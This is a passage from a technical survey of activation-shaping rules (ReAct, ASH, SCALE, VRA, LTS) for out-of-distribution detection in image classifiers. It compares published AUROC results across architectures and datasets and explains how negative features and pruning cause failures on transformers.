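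The published proof uses several approximations, but the result does not depend on them. Write γ for μ/σ, and q for the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For an input with many features and a pruning threshold above zero, the share is

Qp/Q = (1 − p)(γ + C) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), with C = φ(q)/(1 − p),

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. This share falls as γ rises, at every percentile for which the threshold is above zero. The inequality therefore follows from the assumption, and if OOD features have the higher ratio instead, the inequality is reversed.

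If γ is 1 for ID features and 0.5 for OOD features, the features above the 85th percentile hold 35% of the total in ID inputs and 44% in OOD inputs. This makes r 2.83 for ID inputs and 2.26 for OOD inputs, so the ID value is 25% larger. With exp(r), the multipliers are 16.9 and 9.6, and the ID value is 76% larger. This may be why exp(r) worked so much better than r in Djurisic and colleagues' experiment.

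The formula does not explain why SCALE gets worse above the 85th percentile. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a fall in C, but C as they define it keeps rising, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on ImageNet. All the OOD datasets they measured had a lower μ/σ than ImageNet, as the theorem requires. They also tested whether the features are normally distributed before the ReLU, and took average p-values above 0.05 as support. The averages ranged from 0.083 on iNaturalist to 0.296 on ImageNet. If the features were exactly normal, the p-values would average about 0.5, so the normal distribution is at best a rough approximation.

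A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem compares sums of features, while the detection score depends on the head, which gives each feature a different weight. As with the analysis of ReAct, averages alone also do not determine AUROC. Pruning could lower the average ID score more than the average OOD score and still help if it removes enough noise from the OOD scores, which is the effect Sun and Li describe for DICE.

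Results on ImageNet suggest that pruning alone can improve detection. In Djurisic and colleagues' experiment, it raised AUROC on all four test sets. Guglielmo and Masana also report a gain on OpenOOD, with an average of 85.4% for ASH-P and 84.0% for the energy score. AUROC fell only on SSB-hard, from 72.1% to 71.9%. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC declined steadily as they pruned more features without rescaling. They call pruning detrimental in their abstract, but in their introduction they say only that it may hurt in some scenarios.

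### Testing the condition on other networks

Guglielmo and Masana tested the theorem's assumption on OpenOOD's four main setups, all of which have rectified features. The assumption failed in three, where OOD features had a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than in-distribution features. The exception is almost certainly the setup with an ImageNet ResNet-50, the kind of network on which Xu and colleagues had checked the assumption. The other three use a ResNet-18.

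Guglielmo and Masana also sorted the features of each image by size and averaged the resulting profiles. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest features were larger for OOD images than for ID images, as in the running example, but on the ResNet-18 networks they were generally smaller. The three ResNet-18 networks behaved alike despite different training data, so Guglielmo and Masana suggest that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

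The two rules have opposite effects on a different unfamiliar input, whose features (1.7, 1.6, 1.6, 1.5) have no peak. Its score of 3.2 is above the familiar input's 3.0. Keeping only the top two features lowers the scores to 1.65 and 2.0 respectively, so pruning alone corrects the ranking. SCALE makes the error much worse, because this time the unfamiliar input has the higher r (1.94 against 1.5). Its score rises to 22.3, compared with 13.4 for the familiar input.

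To see how often this happens on real data, Guglielmo and Masana subtracted the ID value of Qp/Q from the OOD value at each percentile. In the three setups where the condition failed, the difference was negative at most percentiles. They conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD inputs better than scaling over a broad range of percentiles. This conclusion rests on the same step from sums of features to detection scores as the original theorem, so the scores themselves are a better test. These are the AUROCs that Guglielmo and Masana report, averaged over all the near-OOD and far-OOD sets, with each method's percentile tuned on separate OOD data:

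| Setup | Energy score | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0% | 89.5% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 90.4% |

The condition predicts these results poorly. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where it does not hold, ASH-S is ahead of SCALE, as Guglielmo and Masana's analysis predicts, but only by about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100, that gap is smaller than the variation between the three networks they tested. On CIFAR-10, where the condition also does not hold, SCALE is ahead of ASH-S by 2.3 points. In every setup, the method that is ahead on this measure is also ahead on FPR95.

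SCALE also beats the plain energy score on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, although the theorem's logic implies that scaling should hurt there. One possible reason is that the difference in Qp/Q was negative at most percentiles but not all, so tuning may have found a percentile where scaling still helps. Another is that dataset averages hide how r and the logits vary together across images.

The results support part of Xu and colleagues' claim. In the three setups where ASH-S improves on the energy score, rescaling accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet-200, for example, pruning alone adds 0.5 points, while SCALE adds 2.8 without any pruning. Once the features have been rescaled, pruning adds at most a fraction of a point, and on the ImageNet ResNet-50 it lowers the result by 0.7 points. SCALE is therefore a reasonable simplification of ASH-S, and it also leaves accuracy intact. The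 evidence does not support the broader claim that pruning is harmful in itself, since pruning alone beat the energy score in three of the four setups, including the one where the theorem's condition holds.

On CIFAR-10, neither pruning nor rescaling helps, and rescaling does far more harm. The dataset alone doesn't explain this, because SCALE's effect differs between networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a DenseNet-101, Xu and colleagues found that SCALE raised the energy score's AUROC on SVHN house numbers from 94.0% to 98.7%. With OpenOOD's ResNet-18 networks, also trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE lowered AUROC on SVHN from 91.8% to 84.9%.

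## Do the hand-designed rules work on other networks and datasets?

SCALE improved detection on one CIFAR-10 network and worsened it on another, so a rule's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on the next. There are two ways to test a rule on a new network or dataset. The stricter test keeps the published settings, such as ReAct's 90th percentile, as a user without OOD data might have to. The more lenient test keeps only the form of the rule and chooses new settings for each network, using a tuning set that includes OOD images. A rule that fails with its published settings may only need new ones, but if it still fails after retuning, the problem is probably its form.

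In both cases, the rule should at least beat a plain score computed from unshaped features. The tests below apply the energy score after shaping, so comparing the result with the plain energy score isolates the effect of shaping. A user could also choose MSP, which on many networks is harder to beat than the energy score.

### Published settings on eight ImageNet networks

Zhao and colleagues tested each rule with its published settings on eight ImageNet networks: a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2, two ViTs, two Swin transformers and two MLP-Mixers. The eight OOD datasets were the four from the original ReAct experiments plus Species, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and MNIST.

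The rules in this test include VRA, which sets small features to zero and caps large ones, using fixed published thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet. These were about the 65th and 90th percentiles of features on the ResNet-50 used for ReAct, but they can fall at any percentile on another network. ReAct and BFAct fix only a percentile and recompute the cap from each network's ID features, so they adapt to a new network more than VRA does.

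The table shows AUROC, averaged over the eight OOD datasets and the two networks of each type.

| Method | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | ViT | Swin | MLP-Mixer | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.8% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| Energy score | 81.9% | 68.9% | 68.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| BFAct | 85.9% | 80.6% | 85.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
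| DICE | 84.1% | 69.2% | 49.6% | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| ASH-B | 88.5% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| ASH-P | 83.4% | 20.7% | 21.9% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| ASH-S | 89.2% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 26.6% | 38.3% |
| VRA | 87.7% | 26.2% | 19.0% | 20.0% | 38.2% |

Every rule beats both plain scores on the two convolutional networks. ASH-P, ASH-S and VRA do far worse than guessing on the other six networks. ASH-S falls from 90.3% on the ResNet-50 to 18.5% on ViT-B/16, where its FPR95 is 99.5%.

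Reversing the sign of the ASH-S score on ViT-B/16 would give an AUROC of 81.5%, better than MSP's 77.4%. A user without OOD data could not discover this, and the same reversal on the ResNet-50 would give 9.7%.

ReAct has the best average of the hand-designed rules, 6.9 points above the energy score and 2.8 above MSP. On the two ViTs, it is 10 points better than the energy score but only one point better than MSP, so much of its benefit on transformers comes from compensating for a weak energy score.

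BFAct does slightly better than ReAct on the transformers and much worse on the Mixers. DICE does well on the Mixers, lowering FPR95 on the smaller one from 87.9% to 57.1%, but it is no better than guessing on the Swin transformers. The size of a network can also matter. With the same percentile, ASH-B has an AUROC of 21.7% on the smaller Mixer and 83.2% on the larger one.

### Retuned settings

ASH-S reached only 22.7% on ViT-B/16, even after Guglielmo and Masana tuned its settings on held-out OOD data. It reached 26.9% on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network without rectified features, so the failure is not limited to transformers.

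In Guglielmo and Masana's test, ReAct had a higher AUROC than the energy score on all four newer networks, with gains from 6.8 points on ViT-B/16 to 21.5 on ConvNeXt-B. DICE varied much more. It raised AUROC from 72.4% to 75.5% on ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 76.8% to 43.3% on EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network. SCALE did worse than the energy score on three of the four networks but better on ConvNeXt-B, at 65.2% against 59.4%. Guglielmo and Masana did not report MSP for these networks.

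Kim and colleagues did include MSP in a wider test of ten ImageNet networks, in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They chose each setting by AUROC on OpenOOD's tuning set and tested on its five ImageNet OOD sets. Three of the networks have rectified features: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2. The other seven are ViT-B/16, Swin-B, SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B, BEiTv2-B, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B1. Grouping their AUROCs this way gives the following averages.

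| Method | Three rectified networks | Seven other networks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Maximum logit | 83.4% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Energy score | 83.1% | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| VRA | 86.6% | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| SCALE | 89.1% | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| ASH-S | 88.2% | 30.6% | 47.9% |

ReAct is the only rule with a higher overall average than MSP, and its lead comes from the three rectified networks. On the other seven, it averages slightly less than MSP and beats it only on Swin-B, SwinV2-B and BEiTv2-B. SCALE is the best rule in the table on rectified networks, but on the rest it is worse than even the energy score.

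Retuning helps VRA more than ASH-S. Kim and colleagues set VRA's thresholds as percentiles of each network's features and got an AUROC of 71.8% on Swin-B, compared with 17.6% in Zhao and colleagues' test with fixed thresholds. The two studies used different OOD sets, but the energy score's results differed by only 4 points between them, so most of the improvement probably comes from the thresholds. On ViT-B/16, however, retuning raised VRA's AUROC only from 35.7% to 41.4%.

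These results also depend on the settings included in the search. For ReAct, they included clipping at the 99th percentile, which leaves nearly all features unchanged. For ASH-S, the mildest setting still removed 65% of the features. The search selected 65% on six of the seven networks without rectified features and the harshest setting, 95%, on the seventh.

When the chosen setting is at the edge of the search range, the best one may lie outside it. If ASH-S removed nothing, it would multiply every feature by e and rank inputs much as the plain scores do. A wider search could therefore have avoided the worst results, but only by choosing a setting where ASH-S barely changes the ranking.

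Results can also differ between two sets of trained weights for the same architecture. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested a Swin-B with weights from a different source. The energy score had an AUROC of 95.2% on iNaturalist with these weights, compared with 67.8% in Kim and colleagues' test. SCALE averaged 85.0% over eight OOD sets, one point above the energy score and level with MSP, while ReAct reached 86.7%. ASH failed again, with 53.4% on this network and 36.8% on ViT-B/16.

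ReAct did better in Yang and colleagues' study than in the ten-network comparison. It beat MSP in all five of their setups, by 1.5 to 7.4 points. Whether ReAct is worth using on a transformer therefore depends partly on how that network was trained.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD data

Separating the near-OOD sets from the far-OOD sets in Kim and colleagues' results changes the ranking.

| Method | Rectified, near | Rectified, far | Others, near | Others, far |
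|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.4% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 84.6% |
| Energy score | 75.1% | 88.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% |
| ReAct | 76.1% | 92.6% | 73.2% | 85.1% |
| VRA | 75.0% | 94.3% | 55.5% | 62.6% |
| SCALE | 79.3% | 95.6% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| ASH-S | 77.6% | 95.3% | 35.2% | 27.5% |

On the rectified networks, the rules help mainly with far-OOD data. VRA beats ReAct on far-OOD data but falls behind it on near-OOD data, where VRA does no better than the plain scores. A test with only far-OOD sets, like the original ImageNet experiments, would show a clear benefit from VRA but not its lack of benefit on near-OOD data.

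On the other seven networks, ReAct is half a point better than MSP on far-OOD data and three points worse on near-OOD data. MSP beats ReAct on SSB-hard for all seven networks. The difference is largest on EfficientNet-B1, where MSP scores 70.7% and ReAct scores 61.5%.

ASH-S does worse on the far-OOD sets than on the near-OOD sets, which reverses the usual pattern. On ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC is 33.6% on SSB-hard but 4.5% on iNaturalist. Zhao and colleagues found the same with the published settings on ViT-B/16, where ASH-S scored 28.5% on Species and 6.7% on iNaturalist. When the rule reverses the ranking, it can be most likely to accept as in-distribution the images that differ most from the training data.

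A single unusual test set can also affect an average. In Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, ASH-S has an average AUROC 9.2 points higher than the energy score across eight test sets. About a third of that gain comes from ImageNet-O, where AUROC rises from 41.9% to 67.5%.

### Smaller image datasets

Changing the training data can matter as much as changing the architecture. Zhao and colleagues also tested the rules on three networks for each of the CIFAR datasets: a DenseNet-101, a ViT-B/16 that had been fine-tuned on CIFAR, and a small MLP-Mixer. They again used published settings and eight OOD sets. These are the AUROCs:

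| Method | CIFAR-10 DenseNet | CIFAR-10 ViT | CIFAR-10 Mixer | CIFAR-100 DenseNet | CIFAR-100 ViT | CIFAR-100 Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 93.5% | 97.2% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 88.8% | 75.3% |
| ReAct | 76.5% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 75.9% |
| BFAct | 74.4% | 97.2% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| DICE | 93.3% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 82.3% | 42.1% | 44.5% |
| ASH-P | 94.0% | 95.3% | 66.9% | 81.1% | 87.7% | 65.3% |
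| ASH-B | 94.3% | 69.5% | 53.0% | 83.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| ASH-S | 94.4% | 91.1% | 68.0% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| VRA | 92.8% | 96.9% | 66.0% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 66.0% |

Averaged over the three networks, every rule performs worse than the energy score on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the energy score averages 91.2%, and the best rule, ASH-P, averages 85.4%.

The DenseNet results reverse the ranking of the rules seen on ImageNet transformers. All three versions of ASH improve on the energy score, and ASH-S lowers FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 23.9%. ReAct, the safest rule on ImageNet, raises FPR95 to 82.0%, and BFAct raises it to 84.4%.

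A higher cap might have prevented much of this damage. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues' search chose the 99th percentile for ReAct instead of the 90th, and ReAct's AUROC was then 89.3%, close to the energy score's 89.6%. Neither retuning study included a DenseNet, so this explanation is untested there.

How badly ASH-S fails depends on more than the architecture. It does far better on the CIFAR-10 ViT than on the ImageNet one (91.1% against 18.5%), although both are ViT-B/16 networks and the percentile is higher on CIFAR-10 (95 instead of 90). Its CIFAR-10 result is still 6 points below that of the energy score.

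The ResNet-18 gives a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same while the training data change. Kim and colleagues' retuned results agree with Guglielmo and Masana's: ASH-S and SCALE are below the energy score on CIFAR-10 and above it on CIFAR-100. But both studies used networks supplied with OpenOOD, so they are not fully independent. In Kim and colleagues' results, ReAct and VRA stay within half a point of the energy score on both datasets.

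### A test on radio signals

Shaping rules need only a feature vector and a linear head, so they can also work on data other than images. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) applies ReAct and VRA to radio-frequency fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small irregularities its hardware leaves in the signal. An OOD input here is a signal from a transmitter the classifier was not trained on.

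Their data are recordings of four base stations in Salt Lake City on two days. They trained a one-dimensional ResNet-18 on three stations, treating each station on each day as a separate class, and used the fourth station as OOD data. In one test, they tuned the rules on the fourth station's recordings from the first day and tested them on those from the second, then swapped the days.

| Method | Tuned on day 1, tested on day 2 | Tuned on day 2, tested on day 1 |
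|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.4% | 87.6% |
| VRA | 70.6% | 86.6% |

VRA is 17 points ahead of ReAct in one direction and one point behind in the other. ReAct's AUROC changes by 34 points, even though the OOD signals come from the same transmitter. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the second day's signals are harder to distinguish from those of the known stations.

The experiment shows that the rules can run on radio signals, but it doesn't show that they improve detection. The only comparison without shaping is an autoencoder, a separate network that flags signals it reconstructs poorly. It had an AUROC of 46.7% on both days together. There are no results for MSP or the energy score on the same classifier, so the good scores on day 1 could come mostly from the classifier rather than the shaping.

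### Gains and losses against MSP

A user who wants to avoid shaping can choose MSP or a detector based on distances between features. The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detector uses the distance from an image's feature vector to its k-th closest training vector. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the training features vary and correlate. CADRef measures how far the features are from the average for the predicted class and divides this by a score computed from the logits.

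Kim and colleagues tested these detectors on the same ten ImageNet networks. The table compares each method's AUROC with MSP's, network by network.

| Method | Networks where it beats MSP | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6 of 10 | 6.5 | 8.3 (DeiT3-B) |
| VRA | 3 of 10 | 6.9 | 44.9 (BEiTv2-B) |
| SCALE | 3 of 10 | 9.2 | 30.5 (SwinV2-B) |
| ASH-S | 3 of 10 | 8.5 | 63.7 (BEiTv2-B) |
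| k-NN | 9 of 10 | 6.3 | 2.8 (MobileNetV2) |
| Mahalanobis | 7 of 10 | 7.4 | 27.4 (MobileNetV2) |
| CADRef | 9 of 10 | 8.5 | 0.1 (EfficientNet-B1) |

VRA, SCALE and ASH-S beat MSP only on the three rectified networks, and their possible losses elsewhere are several times larger than their gains. ReAct is much less risky on ImageNet, although the DenseNet result shows it can also fail badly. BFAct and DICE, which were not in this comparison, were tested with their published settings on Zhao and colleagues' eight networks. BFAct beat MSP on six and lost by up to 12.4 points, while DICE beat it on four and lost by up to 31.8.

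The Mahalanobis detector does better than SCALE on the seven networks without rectified features, averaging 86.8% to SCALE's 63.7%, but worse on the rectified ones, averaging 63.5% to SCALE's 89.1%. CADRef does well on both groups and has the highest overall average in the table, 87.1%.

Unlike ASH and SCALE, the distance-based detectors need training data, and the amount can matter. When Yang and colleagues gave the k-NN detector all of ImageNet's training images, it reached 77.8% on ViT-B/16. With about 1% of them, or 13 images per class, it fell to 44.8%.

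## Why do the rules fail on some networks?

SCALE, ASH and VRA work on most ImageNet networks with rectified features and fail on most without them. Negative features, which rectification removes, account for much of this failure, but they harm scaling and pruning in different ways. They cannot explain why SCALE lowers AUROC on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, whose features are all rectified.

### What negative features do to the scaling factor

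SCALE and ASH-S multiply an input's features by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. With rectified features, r is at least 1, and it is higher when the total is spread more evenly across the features.

Guglielmo and Masana point out that negative features remove this guarantee. Positive and negative values cancel in Q, so Q can be near zero or negative, while Qp still consists mostly of large positive values. The table shows this for two new inputs, with Qp again computed from the top two of four features.

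| Input | Features | Q | Qp | r | r from absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (ID) | (2, 1, −1, −1.5) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.17 | 5.5/3.5 = 1.57 |
| Unfamiliar (OOD) | (5, 0.5, −0.5, −4) | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 10/9 = 1.11 |

The unfamiliar input has a slightly higher ratio than the familiar one, although it should have a lower ratio because it is far more peaked. The ratio is also unstable. Changing the familiar input's last feature from −1.5 to −2.5 moves r from 0.17 to −0.17. With absolute values, positive and negative features no longer cancel, and the familiar input has the higher ratio, as intended.

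The same thing happens on real images. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim and colleagues plotted r for ImageNet and five OOD datasets. On a ResNet-50, r was clearly higher for ID images. On ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, r did not separate ID from OOD images and was sometimes higher for OOD images.

### Where the negative features come from

Layer normalisation is the main source of the problem in most of these networks. ViTs, Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and MLP-Mixers all apply it after their last block. It centres each input's features, so they sum to zero before the learned scale and offset are applied. Without that last step, r would be zero for every input and SCALE would multiply everything by 1. The learned scale and offset move the sum away from zero, but Q then depends on which features they enlarge, and much less on how evenly the input's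 total is spread.

Activation functions matter less than they might seem to. In Guglielmo and Masana's list of leading ImageNet models, six of the eight without rectified features use GELU, and the other two use SiLU, another smooth relative of the ReLU. GELU cannot produce large negative features directly, because its output never falls below about −0.17. In ViTs and ConvNeXts, however, the GELU inside each block is followed by a linear layer, which can produce values of either sign.

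EfficientNets end with a SiLU and an average over positions, so their features can be negative, though not below about −0.28. Small negative values still add up, so 300 features of −0.1 cancel ten features of 3. In Kim and colleagues' test on EfficientNet-B1, SCALE lowered the energy score's AUROC from 66.6% to 50.8%.

### Why pruning reverses the ranking

Cancellation explains why SCALE's factor becomes uninformative, but ASH's score on ViT-B/16 still distinguishes in-distribution from OOD images, only in the wrong direction. Zhao and colleagues write that some methods do "no better than random guessing" on transformers, and Yang and colleagues describe ASH as near chance on a ViT, but their own AUROCs on ViT-B/16 are well below 50%, at 18.5% for ASH-S and 36.8% for ASH. An AUROC of 18.5% means that the OOD image gets the higher score in more than four out of five pairs. A factor that had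 merely become noise would not reverse the ranking this way.

Pruning causes the reversal. ASH-P prunes without computing the ratio r, and in Guglielmo and Masana's tests it had an AUROC of 22.3% on ViT-B/16 and 16.9% on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE, which uses r without pruning, had 68.6% and 65.2% on the same networks. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failure to r instead, so they list ASH-P as applicable to transformers and ASH-S and SCALE as not applicable.

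ASH keeps the features with the highest signed values. On a rectified network, those are also the largest in magnitude, and everything it removes is small. On a network with negative features, it removes the most negative ones first, however large they are. Suppose the predicted class in the example has the weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, with a bias of zero. The rules then give these maximum logits:

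| Rule | Familiar (ID) score | Unfamiliar (OOD) score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| ReAct, cap 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| ASH-P | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| ASH-S | 1.77 | 3.30 |
| SCALE | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| SCALE with absolute values | 6.02 | 3.04 |

The unfamiliar input has a peak of 5, which supports the class, and a feature of −4, which counts against it. Pruning removes the −4 and keeps the peak, so the unfamiliar input ends up with the higher score. SCALE multiplies the two inputs by nearly the same factor, so it keeps their ranking but hardly changes the relative gap between them.

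ReAct does better because it lowers only the values above a positive cap and leaves every negative feature unchanged. This reduces the largest values while keeping the evidence against the class. VRA does much worse because it also sets low features to zero, which on these networks include most or all of the negative ones. In Kim and colleagues' retuned test, even the mildest setting for VRA removed the lower half of the features. The search chose that setting on six of the seven networks without rectified features, and VRA's average across the seven was about 21 points below ReAct's.

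### Heavier tails on both sides

The example assumes that unfamiliar inputs have larger features of both signs. Kim and colleagues plotted feature values on a logarithmic scale and found this pattern on the networks that end with layer normalisation. OOD images generally had more values far from zero, both positive and negative. ReLU networks can have such extreme values only on the positive side. Yang and colleagues also plotted ViT features and saw a symmetric distribution with no clear difference between ID and OOD images. The two observations may be compatible, since rare extreme values are visible on a logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary plot.

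Heavier tails could explain the reversed rankings. If OOD images have larger positive features, the features that survive pruning are also larger for them, and pruning has removed the large negative features that might have offset these in the logit. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues show the tails but do not test whether they cause the reversal. They also find that contributions lowering the top logit make up a larger share of the total for OOD images than for ID images, which fits this explanation, since removing many of them should raise the top logit more for OOD images.

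If both tails matter, limiting both should work better than limiting one. BFAct limits both, because its formula uses an even power of the feature and so shrinks large negative values as much as large positive ones. That may be why it did slightly better than ReAct on the transformers Zhao and colleagues tested, although it did much worse on the Mixers. The results for LAPS support the idea more consistently. LAPS clips each feature from above and below at limits based on that feature's ID statistics, and Kim and colleagues found that it beat ReAct on all seven networks without rectified features, by 2.9 points on average. However, LAPS also sets separate limits for each feature, which may explain part of the gain.

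### Repairing the factor: LTS and the Absolute Fix

If cancellation is what spoils SCALE, preventing it should restore detection. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a method called LTS that makes such a test possible. On networks with negative features, it works as follows:

1. Set the negative features to zero and divide the sum of the rest by the sum of the largest 5% of features.
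2. Square this ratio.
3. Multiply the original logits by the result and compute the energy score.

LTS uses the rectified features only to compute the factor. The head still receives the original features, so LTS keeps the evidence that ASH discards.

Djurisic and colleagues compared LTS with other methods on the ViTs, Swin transformers and Mixers from Zhao and colleagues' study, using the four OOD datasets from the original ReAct experiments. Averaged over these six networks, AUROC was 64.1% for SCALE, 75.1% for the plain energy score and 80.6% for LTS. MSP, the simplest detector, was still higher at 82.0%. The largest gain of LTS over SCALE was on Swin-S, from 52.2% to 84.9%. LTS also replaces SCALE's exponential with a square, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain comes from handling the signs.

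Kim and colleagues isolated that effect by changing only how SCALE computes r. One version set negative features to zero first, as LTS does. The other, which they call the Absolute Fix, replaced every feature with its absolute value, both in the sums and when choosing the largest features. In both versions, the resulting factor multiplied the original features. These are the AUROCs, averaged over OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets:

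| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | SCALE | SCALE with ReLU | SCALE with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.3% | 72.2% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6% | 77.1% | 72.1% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3% | 73.8% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 77.7% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
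| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5% | 74.4% | 66.6% | 50.8% | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8% | 81.5% | 78.7% | 66.8% | 75.4% | 81.2% |

On six of the seven networks, both repairs improve on SCALE, and absolute values work better than the ReLU. SwinV2-B has one of the largest gains, nearly 30 points, which is strong evidence that cancellation caused most of SCALE's failure there. Much of that gain is on far-OOD data. On iNaturalist, the Absolute Fix raised SwinV2-B's AUROC from 50.2% to 92.6%, above MSP's 89.0%. On SSB-hard it reached only 67.5%, below MSP's 73.3%.

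Preventing cancellation isn't always enough. On EfficientNet-B1, both repairs prevent it, but the ReLU version barely beats the energy score, while the version with absolute values is 13.6 points better. The network's negative features are small and lack the heavy tail that motivated the Absolute Fix, but their sizes still seem to carry useful information.

Part of the gain over the energy score comes simply from multiplying all the logits by a large factor. This makes the energy score rank inputs almost as the maximum logit does, because the exponentials of the other classes become negligible. Kim and colleagues prove that the maximum logit's share of the energy score approaches one as the factor grows. On ConvNeXt-B, this share was 94% for ID images and 88% for OOD images before scaling, and practically 100% for both afterwards.

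On these seven networks, the maximum logit averages 76.9% and the energy score 70.0%. A large factor that was the same for every image could therefore close most of this gap without measuring anything about the features. SCALE with a ReLU averages 76.3%, slightly below the maximum logit. With absolute values it averages 80.6%, so the corrected ratio does help, but this is still just below MSP's 81.2%.

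The Absolute Fix performs worse than the maximum logit on two networks, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B. These are also the two where Kim and colleagues found that the corrected ratio does not clearly separate ID from OOD images. On BEiTv2-B, the ID and OOD distributions nearly coincide, so most of the 14-point gain over SCALE probably comes from removing a harmful factor. On DeiT3-B, the separation looks worse than before the fix. AUROC stays at 80.5%, although FPR95 improves from 65.1% to 62.5%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to irregularities in how often DeiT3-B produces large absolute values.

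### Failures on networks with rectified features

Neither repair can help on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its features are never negative, so taking absolute values or applying a ReLU leaves r unchanged. The problem on this network is that r tends to be higher for OOD images than for ID images.

Guglielmo and Masana found that on this network, unlike the ImageNet ResNet-50, the largest OOD features are below the ID average and the smallest are above it. OOD images therefore have flatter feature profiles, for which SCALE computes a higher r. Clipping is also counterproductive on such a network, because it cuts more from ID images than from OOD images.

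A method that depends more strongly on r should then do more damage, and LTS does. On this network, Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.6% for the energy score, 86.2% for SCALE and 78.8% for LTS. On SVHN house numbers, LTS scored 70.3%, against 91.0% for the energy score. When r is below 2, the square in LTS is more sensitive than SCALE's exponential to relative differences in r between inputs. r is probably usually in this range, because tuning set Qp to use the top 35% of features, and r would then be only 2.9 even if all features were equal.

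The training dataset alone does not determine whether scaling helps. In Djurisic and colleagues' test, LTS raised the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 94.6% to 97.4% on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. The profile does not fully explain the outcome either, since scaling helped on the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 despite the same unfavourable pattern.

Training can also change the outcome even when the architecture and dataset stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including data augmentation, contrastive learning, training on adversarial images, and newer recipes designed for high accuracy. They used eight OOD datasets and tuned the detectors' settings on separate data that included OOD images.

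Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. These results average over detectors that differed widely. SCALE and ReAct did markedly worse on the most accurate networks, while GEN, a score based on the softmax probabilities, hardly declined.

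When the rules fail on a ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues point to strong regularisation, such as MixUp, which trains the network on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. They found that such training compresses the features, makes them sparser, and narrows the range of the maximum logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more. Negative features cannot be the reason, because a ResNet-50 ends with a ReLU.

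Sparsity can stop SCALE from treating peaked and even inputs differently. At the 85th percentile, Qp includes the top 15% of an image's features. If at least 85% of the features are zero, Qp includes every nonzero feature and r is exactly 1. If this is true of every image, SCALE multiplies all their features by the same factor, e. Krumpl and colleagues do not report whether any of their networks are that sparse, but the closer a network comes to this limit, the less r can vary between images.

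## Does adapting the rule to each input help?

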